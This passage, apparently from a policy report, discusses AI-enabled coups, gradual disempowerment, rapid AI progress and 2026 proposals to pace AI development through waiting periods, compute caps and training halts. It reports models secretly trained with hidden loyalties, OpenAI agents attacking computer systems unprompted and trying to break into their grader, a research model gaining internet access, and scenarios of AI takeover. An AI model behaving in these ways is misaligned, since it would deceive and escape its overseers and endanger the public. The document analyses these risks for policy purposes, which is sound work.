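Patel's argument is persuasive about the risk that models might act against their developers. It is less persuasive about misuse, since a company can vet its employees but not millions of customers. A release would also let rivals distil the model. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, but then competitors could not use them to catch up.

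If the best models stay internal, outsiders can't tell how far ahead a company is or how soon AI will take over more of its research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the most helpful figures would include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company, how the company divides its research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. METR's assessment gave a partial view of one company over 11 weeks. A government that judged the industry by its public products could learn of a company's decisive lead only after the company had begun to use it.

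### How AI could help a small group seize power

Nobody can seize or hold a country alone, because other people have to carry the weapons, run the ministries and keep the electricity on, and they can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the forces did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

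Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could order AI systems that obey them personally, even when their instructions break the law.
- Somebody inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person while appearing to obey the law. If those models then helped to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could spread to later models, including ones that armies and ministries buy.
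- A small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development. A company whose lead had grown from six months to 30 would be in this position.

Someone who already commands automated armed forces could use them to stage a coup. An elected leader could use loyal AI to gradually weaken courts, elections and the press. A group outside the government could also build its own armed force, though it would need factories as well as capable software.

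Replacing many people with copies of one AI model can make it less likely that anyone resists a plot, because copies tend to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If 20 copies of one AI system replace the officers and all decide alike, the chance falls to 10%. With four independent systems it is 34%, so an army would be safer if it bought AI from several suppliers, as the report recommends.

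Its other safeguards also avoid depending on one person. It says AI companies should train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and prevent anyone, including senior staff, from using powerful models without a record. Companies should also share strong capabilities with several parts of government and other trusted organisations, so that no small group has sole access to them. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and require military systems to obey the law.

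An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders could do so more dependably than a person. Soldiers can be frightened or bribed, and a leader can replace those who won't obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the government sent the army in anyway. But whoever controls an AI system's training can remove its refusals from every copy at once. The system also has to recognise which orders are illegal, and a mistake could prevent a legitimate government from acting in an emergency.

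People plotting a coup would have reason to hesitate, because they would have to trust AI with weapons. The people Mills interviewed described the most advanced internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Anyone who used such a model for a coup might lose power to it. Armed forces also rely on people, and replacing those people would take far longer than training a better model. This delay gives governments time to adopt the safeguards, but it offers less protection against a leader who mainly needs to replace office staff.

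### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without any plot or sudden jump in AI ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people influence them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. To get that work, institutions have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, institutions no longer have to do this, and people may also find it harder to influence them directly.

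For example, replacing workers with AI can reduce a state's tax revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts tax at about a third of what a typical employer spends on a worker. Suppose a firm spends $90,000 a year on a clerk, of which the state receives $30,000. If the firm replaces the clerk with an AI agent that costs $10,000, it keeps the other $80,000 as profit, and the state receives $16,000 at a tax rate of 20%. If the agent comes from a foreign AI company that raises its price enough to take that profit, the state may receive almost nothing.

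The paper simulates this process in an economy where the owners of AI can be abroad. In the simulation, foreigners come to own about 70% of the capital stock, or nearly all of it if AI suppliers can raise their prices as automation spreads.

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has reason to write laws that suit them. Those laws help the companies replace more workers, so the government relies on them even more. AI may also produce most of the news and entertainment through which voters learn about these changes. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, because AI does the job better or more cheaply.

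### Ownership, votes and law

People who lose their wages to AI can still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AI did earn wages, states could tax them heavily. But ownership is very uneven, with the richest tenth of American households owning close to nine tenths of the shares held by households. The essay therefore argues that power will probably become concentrated in a few people rather than be lost by everyone.

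The same essay questions how the leaders of the most powerful states and companies could lose power if AI did what its developers intended. These leaders, perhaps a few dozen people, would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to make agreements to limit competition. The essay's guess is that all people losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AI.

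This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but people outside the small group could still lose it. Owning shares may not protect them, because new AI companies could replace the companies they invested in, and property is safe only as long as the state protects it.

People without jobs can still vote, and governments spend heavily on one such group, pensioners. Public social spending averages about a fifth of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and pensions are the largest item. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that states with universal suffrage have always left economic power largely unchecked and will do the same with AI. Social spending on this scale suggests that the argument goes too far. But pensioners once worked and usually have relatives who still do, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a state would treat a population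 whose work nobody needed.

Laws and constitutions can protect people who have no economic power, as long as someone enforces them. Today they are enforced by judges, police officers and officials who mostly follow the rules even when a leader would prefer otherwise. If AI did their jobs, people's rights would depend on whose instructions it followed. The safeguards against coups would therefore also help protect people against the slower loss of power.

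People might also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because they react to what they think is coming. The American data-centre projects cancelled after local resistance are a small example. However, a strike has little force against an employer that no longer needs the strikers, so resistance would work best while people still do much of the work.

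Delegating work to AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of regaining it. A tax office that lets AI decide its cases can reverse course if it has the legal right to overrule the system, a different system to switch to, and staff who still understand tax. It could lose those staff without anyone deciding that it should, just as software companies may run short of experienced reviewers.

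Some people doubt that it would be bad for humanity to lose relative power peacefully. In a reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett compares humanity with the aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution without most people regarding this as bad. But aristocrats lost influence to other people, many of whom gained from the change. The comparison is reassuring only if people at least keep their legal protection and share in the new wealth.

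### Work and political rights in history

80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* links the spread of modern democracy to industrial countries' need for educated, informed citizens, without whom they could not use new technology and stay competitive. If that need helped to create democracy, AI could weaken democracy by removing the need.

History only partly supports this. The Soviet Union industrialised and educated its population without free elections. India held its first national election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when fewer than one adult in five could read. Rights also depended on wars, independence movements, ideas and the threat of revolt.

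Being needed gives workers bargaining power only if they are free enough to withhold their work, and it has sometimes made people less free. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* uses the serfs of the Russian Empire as its example of people with no say in how their state was run, yet the empire depended on their work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that landowners tied peasants to the land because workers were scarce and could otherwise leave for better terms. After the Black Death, a shortage of workers helped English peasants gain higher wages and more freedom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom.

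Oil states are the closest modern comparison to governments funded by AI, since they can raise money without taxing much work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that AI-funded governments would neglect their citizens, and proposes taxing the use of AI before that happens. It wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with Venezuela, among countries where most people live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs, schools and hospitals while allowing little political opposition. People who depended on an AI-funded state could likewise live comfortably but have no say in how it was run.

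Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their income from resources grew. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

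*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It found that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If AI has a similar effect, the risk that a government can ignore its citizens is greatest where the state receives the profits from AI and democratic institutions are already weak. In a country that imports its AI, the government may still need its citizens' support but no longer be able to raise enough tax to provide for them.

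## Whether public institutions can keep up, and proposals to slow the pace

Even a government that still needs its citizens' support takes time to notice a new problem, agree on a response and put it into effect. If AI fits several years of progress into one, governments will have more decisions to make and less time for each. They could use AI to work faster or try to slow AI development.

### A century of progress in ten years

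MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research worldwide grows by about 4% a year, while the research that AI could do grows about 25-fold. This is because running a model of a given ability costs a tenth as much as it did a year earlier, and companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run it on.

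At first this growth makes little difference. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as people do. After two years of 25-fold annual growth, it does about 60% as much as people, and after three years it does more than 15 times as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. It would take more than ten times the usual effort, because some work is duplicated and ideas get harder to find. They calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year. The equation used earlier for AI research gives a higher figure if duplication is common, about 8,500-fold with λ at 0.6. But even in their conservative scenario, the research effort supplied by AI grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Their conclusion therefore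 holds even if the required rise is much larger than they estimate.

A more serious doubt is that extra thinking may not make up for a shortage of laboratories, equipment and time to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times more research effort, but if thinking and experiments are strong complements, no amount of extra thinking would be enough. They reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. AI could also plan experiments better and replace some of them with simulations. The argument about averages is sound for overall progress, but less so for the dangers they describe, because many of those depend on laboratories or factories. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

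Governments would then face many unfamiliar problems at once, including engineered diseases and swarms of tiny armed drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. In the same few years, governments might have to deal with AI systems that escape human control and leaders who use automated armies to seize power. They would also have to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm, whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration, and who may claim resources in space. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse.

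To show what faster change would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

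### What AI could speed up in government

Technology could accelerate without people thinking or talking any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world in which technology advances at its normal speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed schedules and learn from mistakes that take years to appear. For example, a government can't tell whether a new school curriculum helped students find work until those students have left school.

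AI could also help governments make decisions. An AI system could read 10,000 responses to a public consultation overnight, look for loopholes in a draft law and work out what each side in a negotiation might accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building these tools now and removing rules that needlessly keep officials from using them.

How much AI would speed up rulemaking depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose a new safety rule takes 24 months: ten for analysis and drafting, four for public consultation, six for debate and voting, and four for companies to prepare. If AI cuts the first step to one month, the rule takes 15 months. Shortening it further would mean giving the public, legislators or companies less time. AI might help them use the shorter time well, but people without good AI tools would find it harder to take part.

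Some problems may also arise before AI advisers are reliable enough to help with them. A regulator that gets its advice from a leading AI company's model would have to trust the company it regulates.

### How long laws and court cases take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow ordinary lawmaking can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it came into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the first of these duties to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and the rest to August 2028.

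Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely program. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises about 1,400-fold during a process as long as the EU's. If AI progress became twice as fast, such a process would last long enough for about 13 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

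Other parts of the Act applied sooner, including bans on practices such as social scoring, which took effect in February 2025. The amendment was in force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The EU therefore chose much of the delay, because it wanted to give companies time to prepare and the technical standards were not ready.

Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But the danger was obvious, and most legislators agreed that people needed money. A gradual rise in AI ability inside a few companies might not produce the same agreement until something had gone badly wrong.

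Courts can temporarily block an action within days, but a final ruling may take years. Oracle sued Google in August 2010 for copying Java code, and the Supreme Court decided the case in April 2021. Elections to the U.S. House of Representatives are held on fixed dates every two years, so if the pace of progress doubled, as much would happen between elections as previously happened in four years.

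### The 2026 campaign to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Eventually 1,386 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

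*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AI reaches a given level of capability. A government could let development go faster when safeguards are good and slow it when they are not. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) supports developing ways to do this, but points out that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. People who support pacing can therefore still disagree about every specific rule.

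In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked. The agents had also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Little damage resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

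Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for the leading AI companies. It would require them to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing, admit independent evaluators to their offices, and wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block dangerous training or releases. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's further conditions that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

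### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company could not use a new model for research on more capable AI until a fixed time had passed. This would slow the feedback from better AI to faster research, but researchers could keep using older models. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Models improving at the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would advance as much in that time as they used to in four to six months.

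Suppose each new generation of AI takes 12 months of research at the original pace and doubles the speed of research. With a two-month wait, researchers spend the first two months of every stage using the previous model.

| Research speed with the newest model | Time to the next generation without a wait | Time with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 4 months |
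| 8 times | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 10.5 months | 13.5 months |

Each wait costs only one month, because the older model works half as fast as the new one. In general, the cost is:

length of the wait × (1 − speed with the old model / speed with the new model)

If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by about five days. But a wait adds proportionally more time as research accelerates. In the table, it lengthens the first stage by a sixth and the last by two thirds.

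An auditor can check that a company has observed a waiting period only by knowing when it finished each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company file a "hash", a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The hash identifies the model without revealing it. The waiting period would start on the day of filing, and until it ended the company could use those weights only for safety tests and further training.

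A hash can't show what the company does with the model afterwards. The company could run the new model on chips that the auditor doesn't monitor. It could also claim that each version is only slightly better than the last and so needs no wait. To prevent this, the proposal compares every version with the last model that completed its wait, but this requires tests that can measure the difference. Some faults, such as those that appear when many agents work together for weeks, may not show up in a short test.

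### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators check whether a company keeps its other promises and can report dangers that it would prefer to keep private, but they don't slow research by themselves. Amodei wants them to have roughly the same access as employees and to examine how companies train models as well as the finished products. He cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

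Bank supervisors noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not make the bank fix them before it collapsed in March 2023. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An AI evaluator with no power to stop a project could likewise find problems that the company does not fix. Evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation if it can decide what they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

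### Limits on computing power

A government could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15% and want companies to use the rest for customers and safety research. In their example, an unrestricted company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so the cap would cut that compute to about a quarter of its previous level.

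If people do the research and labour and compute are equally important, the compute cap would roughly halve research effort. If AI does the research on chips covered by the cap, the cap also reduces labour, and research effort would fall to about a quarter of its previous level. A compute limit would therefore have a larger effect as companies automated more of their research.

The effect would also wear off as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, 15% of the new total would equal its old research compute after about 13 to 16 months. Serving more customers could even bring in more money for chips. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage or set a fixed amount.

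Under such a cap, each company would record who used its chips, for how long and for what, and an outside auditor would check the records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other form of pacing needs these records too, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

The records have to be accurate even when companies have a strong reason to cheat. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude that basic audits would not be good enough, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model easier to correct may also make it more useful.

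### Halts to training

Stopping a large training run delays the model it would have produced, but researchers can keep looking for better algorithms unless the halt also covers experiments. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the company will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

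In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, mainly because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can take away much of one company's lead and still make little difference to when the first dangerous system appears.

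The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and other safety projects. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. An estimate of two to three days doesn't include the value of this work.

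OpenAI has halted work twice in response to specific problems. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI describes the second halt in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and says it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Short pauses like these can give a company time to fix a known fault, but they don't slow progress much.

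A long halt on large training runs could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If researchers tripled algorithmic efficiency during a year-long halt, the next large run would achieve three times as much with the same chips, and the company running it would probably have bought more chips too. A halt that also covered small experiments would be harder to check, because auditors can spot a large training run more easily than scattered experiments.

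### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project's estimates for the main proposals differ widely:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run six weeks later | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
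| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently support the project's estimates. The project's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is unlikely.

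Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Neither waiting period is long enough by that standard, and the compute cap would barely meet it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

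### What governments have agreed to

Governments have so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Accord has moved much faster than the EU's law, but a company could abandon its commitments if they became expensive. Auditors could check safety practices under the Accord, but the commitments do not limit the speed of AI research.

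Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If the forecasts of full research automation in 2027 are right, countries might still be negotiating when it happens, though shared rules on disclosure could help them notice it.

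### Regulatory capture and competition with China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competition, Axios reported in December. If the required audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but half at a start-up with sales of $100 million. A percentage cap on research compute could also preserve the leaders' advantage, because 15% of a large stock of chips is more than 15% of a small one.

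Whether the rules protect leading companies depends on how legislators write them. The rules could exempt small developers, and a waiting period would mostly restrict companies with the most advanced models. Amodei also supports stricter state laws and continued liability, which fits poorly with Sacks's charge. But Sacks has good reason to be suspicious when companies propose limits on how fast they compete, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

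Others worry that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if American companies used only a third of theirs for research, that would be three times China's total. But Parrack also says this advantage could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if China got around American export controls.

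Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. If China were unaffected, a one-year American slowdown would erase America's lead of about seven months.

### Calls for a full stop

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he assumes, a 14-day wait for each would delay that point by at most 84 days.

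Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to continue, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

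Amodei thinks a full pause is both impossible and undesirable. He wants the medical and economic benefits of AI, fears authoritarian states would build it first, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Much of this dispute depends on how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would help a great deal, a strong domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks a deal between the two countries is probably necessary. Nobody has yet aligned a system more capable than people at everything, so there is no past case to base an estimate on.

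### Institutional reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both AI companies and many of their critics pay too much attention to the speed of AI progress. They expect AI to improve quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it transforms society. They therefore want governments to reform the institutions that are too slow, and to prepare society to limit and recover from the damage AI causes.

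Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where clinical trials may still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. They would ask which parts of drug testing regulators could safely make faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Some people instead treat the delay as proof that AI will have little effect, and others assume that superintelligence will remove it. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

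Resilience matters more if capable AI models are widely available, because rules for a few leading companies won't stop everyone who might misuse one. A hospital could keep paper procedures to use when its computers fail, and a power company could keep staff who know how to run the grid without AI. These preparations would help whether a failure came from an attack, a faulty update or a badly behaved agent. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

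Resilience works best against damage that people can survive and learn from. It offers less protection against an engineered disease that kills most people, or AI systems that permanently take control. Kapoor and colleagues doubt the fastest forecasts, partly because expert reviewers in their tests rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If those forecasts are right, institutions may not have time to reform, because training staff, replacing old equipment and changing drug regulation all take years. A slowdown would also give governments more time to build resilience. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't want slowing down to become a goal in itself.
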